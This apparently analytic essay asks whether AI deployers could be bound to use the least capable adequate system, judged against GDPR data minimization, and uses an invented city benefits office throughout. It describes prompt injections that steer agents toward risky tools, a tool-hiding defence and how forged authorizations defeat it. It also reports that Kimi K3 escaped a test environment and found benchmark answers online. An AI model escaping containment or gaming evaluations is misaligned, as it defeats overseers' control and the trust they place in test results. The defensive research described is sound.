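# A duty to use the least capable adequate AI system, judged by the record of data minimization

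## The proposed rule and why data minimization is a test of it

Capability minimization is the rule that a deployer should use the least capable AI system adequate for the task. A deployer is an organization that uses an AI system, such as a hospital or a city government, as distinct from the developer that builds it. A system's capability consists of the model's skill, the breadth of its skills, its autonomy, and the tools and data it can reach. A system is adequate if it meets a performance standard set for the task before systems are compared.

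People support the rule for different reasons. Some AI safety researchers regard capability itself as a hazard. Security engineers want to limit the damage a hijacked or mistaken program can do. Others object to the money and electricity used to run a very large model when a small one could do the job. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, takes this third view and sets out the rule in detail. Under its procedure, a team first asks whether the job needs AI at all, since a fixed rule or a form may be enough. The team then declares a performance bar and chooses the smallest model that clears it. It must be able to show why it rejected smaller candidates, including simple rules and older kinds of machine learning. According to the paper, the present waste arises because hardly anyone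 bases the performance requirement on the user's task, so teams have no standard for judging whether a smaller model would do.

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, write a version of the idea as an optimization problem:

minimize E[g(x)] subject to E[r(x, y)] ≥ u₀

Here x is a request, y is the model's answer, and g(x) is how much of the model's internal computation the operator lets that request use. The score r rates the answer from 0 to 1, u₀ is the minimum average score the operator requires, and E is an average over requests. Capability minimization also tries to reduce one quantity while keeping performance above a floor. Rauba and colleagues can work on the problem because they constructed the quantity themselves. Their g sets the rank of the model's weight matrices (roughly, how many independent components of each matrix the model may use), and a higher setting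 can compute everything a lower one can. An organization comparing three vendors' products has no equivalent setting to adjust.

The two proposals also minimize slightly different things. Ravindran and colleagues minimize computation and memory, but a small model does not always make a less capable system. A small model with permission to change payment records can do more harm than a giant model that only answers questions.

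### A policy or a duty

An organization can adopt capability minimization as its own policy. Its engineers decide what "less capable" means, its managers grant exceptions, and the organization can drop the policy if it turns out to be a bad idea. The Indian white paper is close to this version. It proposes commitments for public-interest AI, with frugality as the default, and cites a 2021 UNESCO recommendation in favor of resource-efficient methods, but neither the commitments nor the recommendation has the force of law.

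A legal duty has to work even when deployers would rather not comply. An outsider, such as a regulator or a judge, must be able to tell a breach from a reasonable difference of opinion. But the deployer has a motive to describe its task so that the system it already wanted looks necessary.

An invented case shows how much turns on that description. A city benefits office receives letters from people who claim housing or disability support. Staff sort each letter into the right queue and draft a reply, and the office wants software to help. It can choose among three systems:

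- A keyword classifier looks for words such as "appeal" or "new address" and assigns the letter to a queue. It cannot write, so clerks go on replying from templates.
- A small language model on the city's own server reads the letter, picks a queue and drafts a reply. It sees the letter and nothing else.
- A frontier agent (an agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools over many steps) opens the claimant's case file, checks dates and payments, and drafts a reply with that person's own figures in it.

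If the office defines the task as sorting letters, the rule probably selects the classifier. If the task also includes drafting polite replies, the rule selects the small model. If the task is to answer each claimant's question correctly, the office has a decent argument for the agent, because many of those questions concern money and deadlines that appear only in the case file. The letters are the same in all three cases, and the office wrote each definition itself.

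### Three older arguments for using less

The oldest source of the rule is a principle of computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists least privilege among eight design principles for controlling who can read or change stored information. Every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage a program can do by accident, since it can't alter files it has no access to. They add that having fewer privileged programs means fewer unplanned interactions among them and fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. In one of their examples, an airline lets reservation agents book and cancel seats for passengers whose names they can supply, but might not let them print the whole passenger list, so that a police request for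 the list has to go to the right level of management.

Under fail-safe defaults, another principle in the same paper, the designer must justify granting access but not refusing it. Advocates of capability minimization want the same presumption for skill and autonomy, so the office should have to explain why it needs the agent.

Least privilege does not transfer easily to AI systems. A privilege is an entry in a list, which an administrator can read, compare with another list and revoke. (Saltzer and Schroeder use "capability" to mean an unforgeable ticket that admits its holder to a stored object, not a skill.) It is unclear what the equivalent entry would be for a language model's knowledge of chemistry or its ability to plan. Rauba and colleagues name this as the real obstacle, and say that deployed language models almost never follow least privilege, because a single access point serves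 every user and every request.

Even a clean list of permissions may not be enough to limit what an agent can do. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that agents can combine, approve and amplify permissions across workflows, and proposes "least autonomy" as the wider principle. In the benefits office, for example, an agent with permission to read case files and send email can email one claimant's file to another, although no administrator decided to allow that.

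Saltzer and Schroeder say that their principles are not absolute rules and "serve best as warnings". They treat a violation as a symptom of potential trouble that should make the designer look again. *Minimal Oversight* (2026), a theoretical paper on governing delegated AI systems, says least privilege has "remained a heuristic for fifty years" and proposes replacing it with a formula that minimizes the cost of oversight subject to a required quality. The formula rests on simplifying assumptions, including that every outcome is either a success or a failure, which is not true of letters to a benefits office.

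The second source comes from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the Web. In *The Rule of Least Power*, Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn (2006) advise people who publish on the Web to use the least powerful computer language suitable for the purpose, because less powerful languages are more legible. The most powerful languages can express any computation a computer can perform, so one usually cannot tell what a program written in them will do without running it. Anyone can average, plot or index weather data published as a plain table, but if the same data is wrapped in a Java program, a search engine may not even detect that the subject is weather. Simpler languages are also usually easier to secure, partly because their security holes are easier to find.

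This argument applies fairly well to AI. A clerk can open the keyword list and see why a letter went to the appeals queue. Nobody in the office can do that with the small language model or the agent, so the big loss of legibility comes in moving from the keyword list to the small language model.

An annex to the January draft of *The Principle of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006) lists the comments received, including two objections that matter as much as the rule. Bill de hÓra pointed out that designers often start with a deliberately weak language and later have to add power to it. The editors responded with a paragraph conceding that clumsy workarounds for a language that is too limited create complexity of their own. Jon Hanna observed that JavaScript owes some of its power to the browser features it can reach, so comparing languages alone misses part of the danger. The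 editors were inclined not to address this objection, but it also applies to the small model with access to payment records.

The third source is Yudkowsky's *Minimality principle*, a wiki entry last edited in October 2017. Yudkowsky considers the first sufficiently advanced AI, which did not yet exist, and holds that in such a dangerous setting, a slightly more powerful system is slightly more dangerous. He wants such a system to carry out whichever plan needs the least dangerous thinking, even if another plan involves fewer actions that look risky. For example, searching for strategies across every possible domain might be dangerous. If so, most routine operations should stay within one domain, and the wide searches should be rare, visible to the programmers and done only with their permission. The same entry on Arbital appears under a heading that defines a "principle" as a very general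 design goal.

The idea still circulates. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considers handing over to AI systems nearly all the work of building their successors and managing the risks. It argues that if people plan to do this, the safest choice is to use systems only slightly more capable than the work requires.

Of the three sources, only Yudkowsky's treats intelligence as the hazard. It is also the hardest to apply to an ordinary deployer, because he was writing about what to build in an emergency and the benefits office builds nothing. The frontier model exists whether or not the office rents it. Any reason for the office to prefer the small model probably has to come from containment, legibility or cost. These criteria can favor different systems. A frontier model with no access to case files does well on containment and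 badly on legibility, while a keyword classifier allowed to close cases does the reverse.

### What privacy law requires

Yudkowsky, the Web's architects, and Saltzer and Schroeder were all advising designers. Privacy legislators made a rule of the same form binding on organizations that had strong reasons to resist it.

The main modern text is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. Article 5(1)(b), purpose limitation, requires organizations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids further processing incompatible with them, with some latitude for archives, research and statistics. Article 5(1)(c), data minimization, requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes. The second clause depends on the first, because whether data is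 necessary can only be judged against a stated purpose.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains the two principles for lay readers in *Principles of Data Protection*. An organization should determine its purposes when it collects the data and process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose in another way.

Neither clause sets a fixed limit. The French regulator, CNIL, explains in *Taking into account data protection when designing the system* that minimization does not forbid training an algorithm on very large volumes of data, but that developers must think beforehand about which personal data would be of no use. A duty of capability minimization would likewise allow a benefits office to use a frontier agent if it had a reason to.

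The duty falls mainly on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to process the data. The lawyer Thomas Helbing, in *Principles Relating to Processing (Article 5 GDPR)*, reads the principles as also binding processors, the contractors who handle data on a controller's behalf. Article 5(2) adds that the controller must "be able to demonstrate compliance", so an organization that cannot account for its choices is already in trouble. Each member state has an independent data protection authority to enforce these rules, and fines for breaching the principles can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover.

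A European benefits office would be a controller, so the law already regulates one component of its AI agent's capability, its access to data. Because the case files the agent reads are personal data, the office would have to show that the agent needs them to draft replies. Data minimization law does not cover the agent's skill or autonomy.

The wording draws on older privacy rules. In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 required federal agencies to keep only information about a person that is "relevant and necessary" to a purpose that a statute or presidential order requires of them, according to the Justice Department's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974, 2004 Edition* (2004). According to Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2019), American legislators applied these ideas seriously only to government and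 credit reporting, while Europeans extended them to business in general. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* on 23 September 1980. The guidelines called for data to be relevant to their purpose and for that purpose to be specified no later than collection. The European Union adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995 and later replaced it with the GDPR.

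The Directive had required that data be "not excessive". The GDPR's "limited to what is necessary" sounds stricter, but CIPL (2025), a privacy think tank with corporate backing, calls the change "a linguistic rather than a substantive shift". Its members have an interest in that reading. Still, the disagreement shows that the wording leaves much open to interpretation, and Hoofnagle and colleagues concede that parts of the GDPR are vague and aspirational. They write that European organizations work out what the text means partly through routine conversation with regulators, who rarely expect perfect compliance.

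### Seven premises

The argument for capability minimization needs seven premises. Privacy law had to find a counterpart for every one of them.

1. People can rank systems by capability. Somebody has to be able to say which of two systems is the less capable. Privacy law has an easier time here, because a form with nine questions plainly collects less than the same form with a tenth added.
2. The deployer can fix the task. If the office may redefine the task after choosing the agent, the rule binds nobody. Purpose limitation is the counterpart.
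3. Somebody can judge necessity. Would the small model really have failed at the job? Privacy lawyers put the matter as a necessity test, which asks whether less intrusive means would achieve the aim as effectively, and courts have had to apply it.
4. Tests can measure adequacy. The classifier has to be good enough at sorting letters, and "good enough" needs a number or something like one. Article 5(1)(c) contains the counterpart in its first word, since it requires data to be adequate as well as limited.
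5. Less capability means less risk. Privacy law makes the parallel assumption about data, and makes it on firm ground: nobody can steal a record that the office never collected. A weaker AI system may leak less and also misread more letters.
6. An outsider can check compliance. Privacy law answers with the controller's duty to demonstrate it and with an authority that can demand the demonstration. The first of these came late. As Thomas Helbing notes, the 1995 Directive contained no such accountability obligation.
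7. Penalties outweigh the gain from breach. Hoofnagle and colleagues report that few companies complied with the Directive, because its fines were paltry. In 2017 the French regulator imposed its maximum fine on Facebook for tracking users, and the maximum was €150,000.

Data minimization's failures are stronger evidence about the AI rule than its successes. If a premise has caused difficulty in privacy law, where it takes an easier form, as ranking or risk might have, it will probably cause more difficulty for AI. A success in privacy law may depend on some feature of data that AI systems lack. For example, personal data come in separate items, so a controller can remove one question from a form and keep the rest. A general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, is supplied as a whole, so an office that rents one to draft letters also gets its abilities in chemistry and programming.

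Adequacy may be easier to test for AI systems than for data collection. The office can run the small model and the agent on the same thousand old letters and count the mistakes, whereas an official deciding whether to ask for a date of birth can seldom run such a clear test.

A legislator who wants to impose the rule for the sake of safety needs all seven premises, but other advocates need fewer. An office that adopts the rule as its own policy doesn't need outside inspection or fines if its managers are committed to it. Someone who cares only about cost and electricity can drop the premise about risk, though the savings aren't automatic. Ravindran and colleagues want every program to declare an absolute ceiling on the resources it uses, because people use AI more when it is cheaper.

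## Capability and whether it can be ranked

A rule that demands the least of something needs a way to compare amounts of it. Adding a question to a form increases the data it collects, but this kind of comparison fails when each of two forms asks for something the other doesn't. If one form asks for a date of birth and another asks for a postcode instead, they have the same number of items but may not be equally intrusive. A regulator can usually avoid the problem by asking whether the organization could drop an item and still achieve its purpose.

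Mathematicians call this kind of comparison a partial order because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. In a partial order, "least" and "minimal" mean different things. The least option ranks below every alternative, while a minimal option is one with no alternative ranked below it. There can be several minimal options and no least one. Supporters of capability minimization call for the least capable adequate system, and so assume that there is one.

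### Two ways to be less capable

Suppose the benefits office sets an accuracy standard for draft replies, and the small language model fails it because claimants write vaguely ("the thing I sent in March") and the model guesses wrong. The office could let the small model look things up in the case file, or it could rent a frontier model that infers what the claimant means from the letter alone. Suppose either option would meet the standard.

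| System | Skill | Breadth | Autonomy | Tools | Data it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, letter only (fails the bar) | Moderate | Many language tasks | Drafts one reply | None | The letter |
| Small model with lookup | Moderate | Many language tasks | Decides what to look up, then drafts | Case-file search | The letter and the case file |
| Frontier model, letter only | High | Far more tasks | Drafts one reply | None | The letter |
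| Frontier agent | High | Far more tasks | Decides what to look up, then drafts | Case-file search | The letter and the case file |

The frontier agent is at least as capable as every other system in every column, so the office can rule it out. The systems in the two middle rows cannot be ranked against each other. The small model with lookup has less skill and breadth, while the frontier model has less autonomy, fewer tools and less data. Both are minimal, meaning that no adequate system ranks below them, but neither is the least capable because neither ranks below the other.

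A regulator could force a ranking by assigning points. Suppose the small model scores 2 for skill and 3 for access, and the frontier model scores 4 and 1, so both total 5. Counting skill double ranks the frontier model as more capable, 9 to 7, while counting access double ranks the small model as more capable, 8 to 6. The regulator could not find the correct weights by experiment, because choosing them means judging which kind of capability is worse to have available but unused.

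### Skill is hard to pin down

Comparing models on skill alone helps only somewhat, because a model's skill varies a great deal from one kind of task to another. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, scored close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, but lagged far behind them in cybersecurity and mathematics. The cybersecurity result comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments' AI evaluation bodies. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the testers took 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and tracked how far each model got toward exploiting them. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, and Kimi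 K3 scored well below that.

An office would therefore have been right to rank Kimi K3 almost level with the frontier on a general index, and also right to call it clearly less capable if the office was measuring hacking ability.

A score also depends on how hard the tester tries. Elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do through prompts, tools or further training, often reveals more than a first test. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) examines the footnotes to Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3's successor. Moonshot ran the new model at maximum reasoning effort and mostly inside Claude Code, a program that lets a model work on software. The scores for competitors came from public leaderboards, other companies' documents and Moonshot's own runs. The same model would probably score worse at a lower reasoning effort and in a simpler program.

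So a test result mostly gives a lower bound on what a model can do. If the small model can't calculate a backdated payment today, it may manage once somebody in the office writes a better prompt or connects a calculator. Scores can also overstate a model's ability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, recalls that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and found a benchmark's answers online. An inspector who checks data minimization by counting the questions on a form has neither problem.

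### The frontier moves

Many versions of the rule would compare a system with the best one available, but the best system soon changes. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, lagged behind closed models in reaching the same scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

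Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones, about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. That length doubles roughly every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means that they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long. Mozilla adds that either kind of model is adequate for tasks under eight hours, and answering a letter takes a clerk only minutes.

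A law might require offices to justify any use of a "frontier" model. If it defines the frontier by comparison with the newest systems, a model leaves the category within months, and an office that broke the rule in September can comply by December while using the same model. If the law sets a fixed score instead, small, cheap models will eventually pass it, and the test itself becomes outdated. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to measure all past models with one set of benchmarks, because "every benchmark is a product of a particular era". Legislators writing about personal records in 1974 and 2016 did not have this problem, because the meaning of "date of birth" does not change from year to year.

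### Hiding tools until the next step needs them

Researchers have made more progress by leaving the model unchanged and limiting what it can use. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) observe that most agents can see all their tools all the time. An agent summarizing an email doesn't need a tool for sending or deleting email. If it can see those tools while it reads, an attacker can put an instruction to use them in the email (a prompt injection), and the only protection is for the model to ignore it. Iyer and Babu treat every visible tool as temporary authority, which the system should grant for one step and then withdraw.

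In their design, each tool comes with a short contract. It lists the facts the tool needs before it can run, the facts it produces, its risk level (low, medium or high), and any authorization it requires. Sending an email is high-risk, for example, and requires a confirmed recipient. Before each step, a program outside the model does the following:

1. It searches for the cheapest chain of tools leading from the present state to the goal. Every tool costs 1, plus a risk penalty of 0, 1 or 4 multiplied by a number, λ, that the operator chooses. At the default λ of 2, a high-risk tool costs 9 and a low-risk tool costs 1, so the program prefers a long safe route to a short dangerous one.
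2. It takes the tools on that chain that could run now, and hides all the rest.
3. It also hides any medium- or high-risk tool whose authorization is missing.
4. If nothing is left, it shows the lowest-risk tool that could obtain the authorization, such as a request for confirmation. If no such tool exists, it stops and asks for a person.

Authorization has to come from a trusted source, such as the user's confirmation or verified data about the message, and never from the text of an email.

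Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 simulated office tasks with a registry of 100 tools. In 80 of the tasks, a dangerous tool looked attractive before the agent had authorization to use it. As a worst case, their first test agent was a simple program that obeyed every injected instruction if the tool was visible to it.

| Tools the agent sees | Medium- or high-risk tools visible per step | Share of injections that succeed |
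|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26.00 | 1.00 |
| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 1.00 |
| Every tool that could run now | 1.51 | 0.75 |
| Tools the next step needs | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| The same, with the authorization check | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The agent finished every task under all five arrangements. One of them, keyword matching, hid about 90% of the risky tools but stopped none of the attacks, because the tool the attacker wanted was still visible. Ranking systems by how many tools they have can therefore mislead, since removing tools makes a system safer only if they include the ones an attacker would use.

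Seven commercial and open-weight language models then replaced the simple program for the last two arrangements, and each repeated the drop from 0.25 to 0.00. The 0.25 is the share of attack tasks (20 of 80) that Iyer and Babu had built with a dangerous shortcut, and where possible they forced the model to pick something from a very short menu. The uniform result is therefore less impressive than it looks, because it probably reflects the menus more than the models. But the method is attractive for the same reason, since it doesn't depend on the model's good judgment.

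The check does depend on the contracts. When the researchers let injected text forge an authorization, the success rate went back to 0.25. The check also doesn't stop an agent from misusing a tool after receiving permission. When λ was too low, at 0.5, the program repeatedly chose the dangerous shortcut and then blocked itself, and half of the tasks that needed an authorized action failed. People also have to assign the risk levels. Two annotators disagreed about whether creating a draft is low or medium risk, and about a calendar change that could move a legal deadline. Iyer and Babu settled such disputes by taking the higher level. They wrote the tasks, labels and attacks themselves, and say the most important gap is that they haven't tested on somebody else's benchmark.

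The benefits office could apply the same approach to data. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, propose splitting an assistant in two. A permanent agent keeps the user's profile and never communicates with outside services. For each task, it creates a temporary agent that receives only the information a filter selects as necessary and lasts only until the task is done. An agent handling a change of address would receive the claimant's name and old address but not the medical evidence. However, the filter learns its policy by balancing task success against privacy, so the minimum depends on how someone weighted the two.

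### Measuring autonomy

Permissions can also combine across agents. Suppose the office runs one agent that reads letters and writes notes in the case file, and another that reads the case file and adjusts payments. The first agent has no permission to change payments, but a note it writes may lead the second to change them.

Parisel tries to capture this in numbers. The theory arranges an organization's resources in a tree, like an organization chart, and defines a distance between any two actions, called the blast radius:

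d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources. If they share only the whole organization, D is 0 and the second factor is 1/2. If they share a division, the factor is 1/8, and if they share a department, it is 1/32. F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. In Parisel's worked example, a feed of financial rates and an engineering department's signing key are in the same division and F is 1.75, so their distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22.

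In this model, one agent can influence another if their permissions span at least a distance θ and either the first can write something the second reads or the two can message each other. An agent's effective autonomy is the set of actions it can take itself, plus those of every agent it can influence directly or through a chain. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions. First, no agent's effective autonomy may contain two actions further apart than a budget, τ. Second, the organization must have explicitly approved every link of influence. Third, no pair of agents may form certain dangerous combinations, such as an agent that can influence the agent that approves its access.

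An agent can exceed the budget even if it works alone. In the example, one agent writes audit evidence and reads legal files. It has no contact with any other agent, but it fails because its two permissions are 0.875 apart and the budget is 0.5.

The set is useful for ranking because giving an agent another permission or connection can enlarge its effective autonomy but never shrink it. An inspector can therefore compare a configuration with a pared-down version of itself. The numbers are less useful for ranking. Parisel leaves θ and τ to the organization's security policy and says that the structure of the tree doesn't determine them. The equal multiplier for secrecy and accuracy is also a choice, though a reasonable one, made to avoid favoring either of two kinds of sensitivity that have no natural order. The distance also ignores severity, so reading a record and deleting it are zero apart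 because both concern the same record.

The theory also doesn't measure autonomy in the sense most people mean, which is how much a system does before a person checks its work. The office could handle that with a list of the actions a clerk must approve. Removing an action from the list gives the agent more autonomy.

### Restricting the model itself

None of these methods makes the model less skilled. Rauba and colleagues built a dial that does, the setting g in their optimization problem. They replace each selected weight matrix with a sum of simple components in a fixed order, and let the model use only the first g:

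W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Here each b is a column of numbers, each a is a row, and each product of the two is one component. The settings therefore form a proper order. Simply cutting components from a finished model ruins it, so the researchers trained the full setting and a randomly chosen lower one together at every step. When the model is in use, one part of the system checks each request for signs of risk or difficulty, another picks a setting, and a third enforces it.

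They first tried the dial on a model with one billion parameters, using puzzles such as checking whether the brackets in a string match. Accuracy fell as the setting fell, faster on hard puzzles than on easy ones. The best policy was to start low and raise the setting only when the model was uncertain. This policy met the accuracy target with a lower average setting than any fixed choice, but it had to run some requests more than once.

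In a second experiment, on a model half that size, Rauba and colleagues looked for parts of the network they could restrict to lower performance in one school subject but not the others. Restricting most parts made hardly any difference, but a few mattered for particular subjects. By choosing among those few, they suppressed chemistry, or chemistry and biology together, without lowering performance elsewhere. To check whether the model was merely declining to answer, they used probes that try to read the knowledge from its internal state. At low settings the probes failed too, which suggests that the restriction removed the ability while it was in force.

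This is the nearest thing to "least privilege" for skill, but it would help a regulator very little at present. The order holds only within one model, so it can't rank different vendors' products. Both models were tiny by 2026 standards, and changing the setting requires access to the weights, which an office renting a closed model doesn't have. Rauba and colleagues also warn that clever prompting or further training may recover a suppressed skill. The setting determines which computations the model can reach, but establishing what a determined user can get out of them is the elicitation problem again.

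### What happened when Moonshot removed hacking data

A developer can instead leave a skill out of training. Moonshot did so with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published a comparison of the model trained with and without that skill.

The new model is Kimi K3 with much more training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success, across hundreds of fields at once. The model became better at finding and exploiting software flaws as that training increased. According to Maier, Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the practice tasks. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

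The company then ran an in-house test on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%. Constantin also reports that, on the same test, the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% and an open model from DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, solved 85.7%.

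On a generous reading, the removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the effect looks small compared with the improvement over the predecessor. Without the removal, hacking skill would have risen by 57 points between the two generations, and the removal cancelled fewer than 10 of them, about a sixth. Either the filters missed a lot of relevant material or, more likely, most of the skill came with general programming ability, since understanding how a program manages its memory is a good part of knowing how to break it.

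Removing a subject from training removed only a fraction of the skill, whereas removing a question from a form removes the whole answer. Only the developer could remove the subject or measure the effect. Moonshot's justification was also relative, since the company argued that the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months and so did not extend what attackers could do.

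### A mathematical limit

*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) proves that a related kind of separation is impossible in many cases. In the paper's setting, people send data to a company for one purpose, and their software sends an encoded version instead of the original to prevent misuse. Earlier researchers had hoped for an encoding that would contain only what the task needs.

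Let X be the original record, Z the encoded version, Y the answer the task is meant to produce, and S any other attribute of the person. The benefits office might encode letters and send them to a vendor that rates their urgency. X is then the letter, Y is whether it is urgent, and S could be the claimant's religion or state of health. Stadler and colleagues measure two things:

utility = log₂ (accuracy in guessing Y from Z ÷ accuracy in guessing Y without Z)

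leakage = log₂ (accuracy in guessing S from Z and Y ÷ accuracy in guessing S from Y alone)

Leakage counts only what the encoding reveals beyond the answer Y, which the vendor must learn in any case. What Y itself reveals is the task's fundamental leakage, which no encoding can prevent. For example, if urgent letters come mostly from people who are ill, a vendor that learns a letter is urgent also learns something about the writer's health. An encoding satisfies the least-privilege principle at level γ if the leakage is at most γ for every possible attribute S.

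Under the theorem, an encoding that satisfies the principle at level γ has a utility of at most γ. Suppose half the letters are urgent, so that a blind guess is right 50% of the time, and the encoding raises this to 80%. The improvement is a factor of 1.6, so the utility is log₂ 1.6, or about 0.68. The vendor can then guess some attribute besides urgency at least about 1.6 times as well as it could from the answer alone.

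The proof needs one assumption, that every record could have any of the possible answers. This is realistic if the answer involves judgment, as when two clerks disagree about whether a letter is urgent. The argument then takes two steps. First, the encoding has no information about urgency except through the letter, so it can't be more useful for guessing urgency than it is for guessing the most exposed attribute of the letter. Second, one might expect that telling the vendor the answer would use up some of this exposure, by ruling out some letters. But if any letter could be urgent or not, the answer rules out no letter at all, and the worst-case exposure stays exactly as large as before. In symbols, with L for the leakage of the most exposed attribute:

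utility ≤ L(X → Z) = L(X → Z | Y) ≤ γ

When a fixed rule determines the answer from the record, the assumption fails and the limit disappears. If the office only wants to know whether a letter contains a reference number, its own software can check and send a yes or a no.

The theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks, but it might be one nobody cares about, so the experiments are important. Stadler and colleagues trained networks on about 13,000 photographs of faces to recognize one of twelve attributes, such as whether the person is smiling, and then tried to infer the other eleven from the network's internal encoding. For every task, the encoding's leakage about at least one other attribute exceeded its usefulness for the task. A network trained to detect smiles revealed whether the person was white. When the researchers trained a network to hide the attribute that leaked most, another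 leaked instead. Experiments on hospital records showed the same pattern.

The theorem applies directly when an office sends encoded letters to a language model elsewhere and the task involves judgment. It is about data, and Stadler and colleagues connect their definition to purpose limitation in the GDPR. It also qualifies the idea that data come in separable items, because an office can delete the question about religion and still hold a letter that reveals the answer.

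The theorem concerns what one encoded record reveals about one person, and it contains no measure of what a model can do. Nobody has proved that a model good at programming must be good at hacking. Rauba and colleagues mention the theorem as a possible limit on their method, but their own chemistry result is evidence against such a limit, at least in a very small model. The Moonshot figures fit the pessimistic view better, and they come from a model thousands of times larger.

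### What a rule could compare

An office can list a system's tools, its data sources and the actions it can take without approval, then remove one item, run the same letters again and see whether the drafts still meet the standard. A duty limited to these dimensions could require a minimal system in the mathematical sense, one from which the deployer cannot remove any item without falling below the standard. In the example, the office would have to give up the frontier agent, because the frontier model meets the standard without the case file. It could keep either of the two systems in the middle of the table, and the duty would not rank them. The inspector would have to look at all the agents together, for the reason Parisel gives, and would need agreed risk labels for the tools.

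Breadth, the range of tasks a system can do, allows only a coarse comparison. It is clear without a benchmark that a keyword classifier is narrower than any language model. But nobody can list all the tasks that each of two general-purpose models can do, let alone check that one list contains the other.

A rule that ranks systems by skill would have to name the test, the date, the settings and the number of attempts, and somebody would have to keep replacing the test. The choice of test should follow from the reason for the rule. A legislator worried about hacking needs a hacking test and would learn little from a general index. Kimi K3 and the leading American models were far apart on hacking, although a general index scored them about the same. Electricity use is much easier to rank because energy per letter is a single number on which any two systems can be compared. But a safety rule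 aimed at intelligence itself, the hazard that worried Yudkowsky, would have to rely on the dimension that is hardest to rank.

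## Purpose and who gets to define the task

The benefits office could not use even a perfect ranking of systems until someone defined the task, and the office itself would define it. Similarly, most organizations that hold personal data define their own purposes for it. The legal principle of purpose limitation is meant to hold them to those purposes.

### How specific a purpose has to be

European privacy regulators interpreted the principle of purpose limitation in an opinion of April 2013, while the 1995 Directive was still in force. They issued it through their joint advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party, whose press release *European data protection authorities clarify principle of purpose limitation* (2013) summarizes it.

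The Article 29 Working Party's opinion defines each term in the phrase "specified, explicit and legitimate". A purpose is specified if the controller, by the time it collects the data, has defined the purpose well enough to tell which uses it covers. A purpose is explicit if other people would understand it as the controller does. It is legitimate if it complies with the law in general, including employment and consumer law.

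According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the regulators also wrote that purposes such as "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" are usually not specific enough without more detail. Sweden's regulator, IMY, uses nearly the same list under the GDPR and adds that an employer that logs what its staff do on their computers can't give "checks" as the purpose. The employer has to say what it is checking for, such as technical faults or breaches of internal rules. IMY's reason is that people can't judge from a vague purpose what the organization might do with their data.

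By that standard, "improve productivity", a common reason for buying AI, would fail. But in practice regulators seldom insist on much precision. Britain's regulator, the ICO, advises that an organization that meets its documentation and transparency obligations has probably specified its purposes "without doing anything more". A controller that fills in the forms honestly commits itself to the purpose it states, but the forms don't require that purpose to be narrow.

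Readers of privacy notices don't apply much pressure either. Kyi et al. (2023) interviewed 23 European internet users about how they understood six purposes common in these notices, such as "strictly necessary" and "performance and functionality". According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, most of the descriptions left out what the users wanted to know. The sample is small, but few people who click through these notices are likely to object to a purpose they can't interpret.

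### When the purpose changes

Organizations often find new uses for data they already hold, and European law doesn't forbid this outright. The Article 29 Working Party's position is that a different purpose may still be compatible with the original one, depending on the case. According to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Article 29 Working Party Clarifies Purpose Limitation Principle* (2013), the regulators also recommended ways to strengthen the principle in the GDPR, which was then in draft. The final text includes a compatibility test much like theirs. Unless the person has consented or a suitable law authorizes the new use, Article 6(4) tells the controller to consider:

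- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, especially whether it is sensitive
- the possible consequences for those people
- the safeguards, such as encryption.

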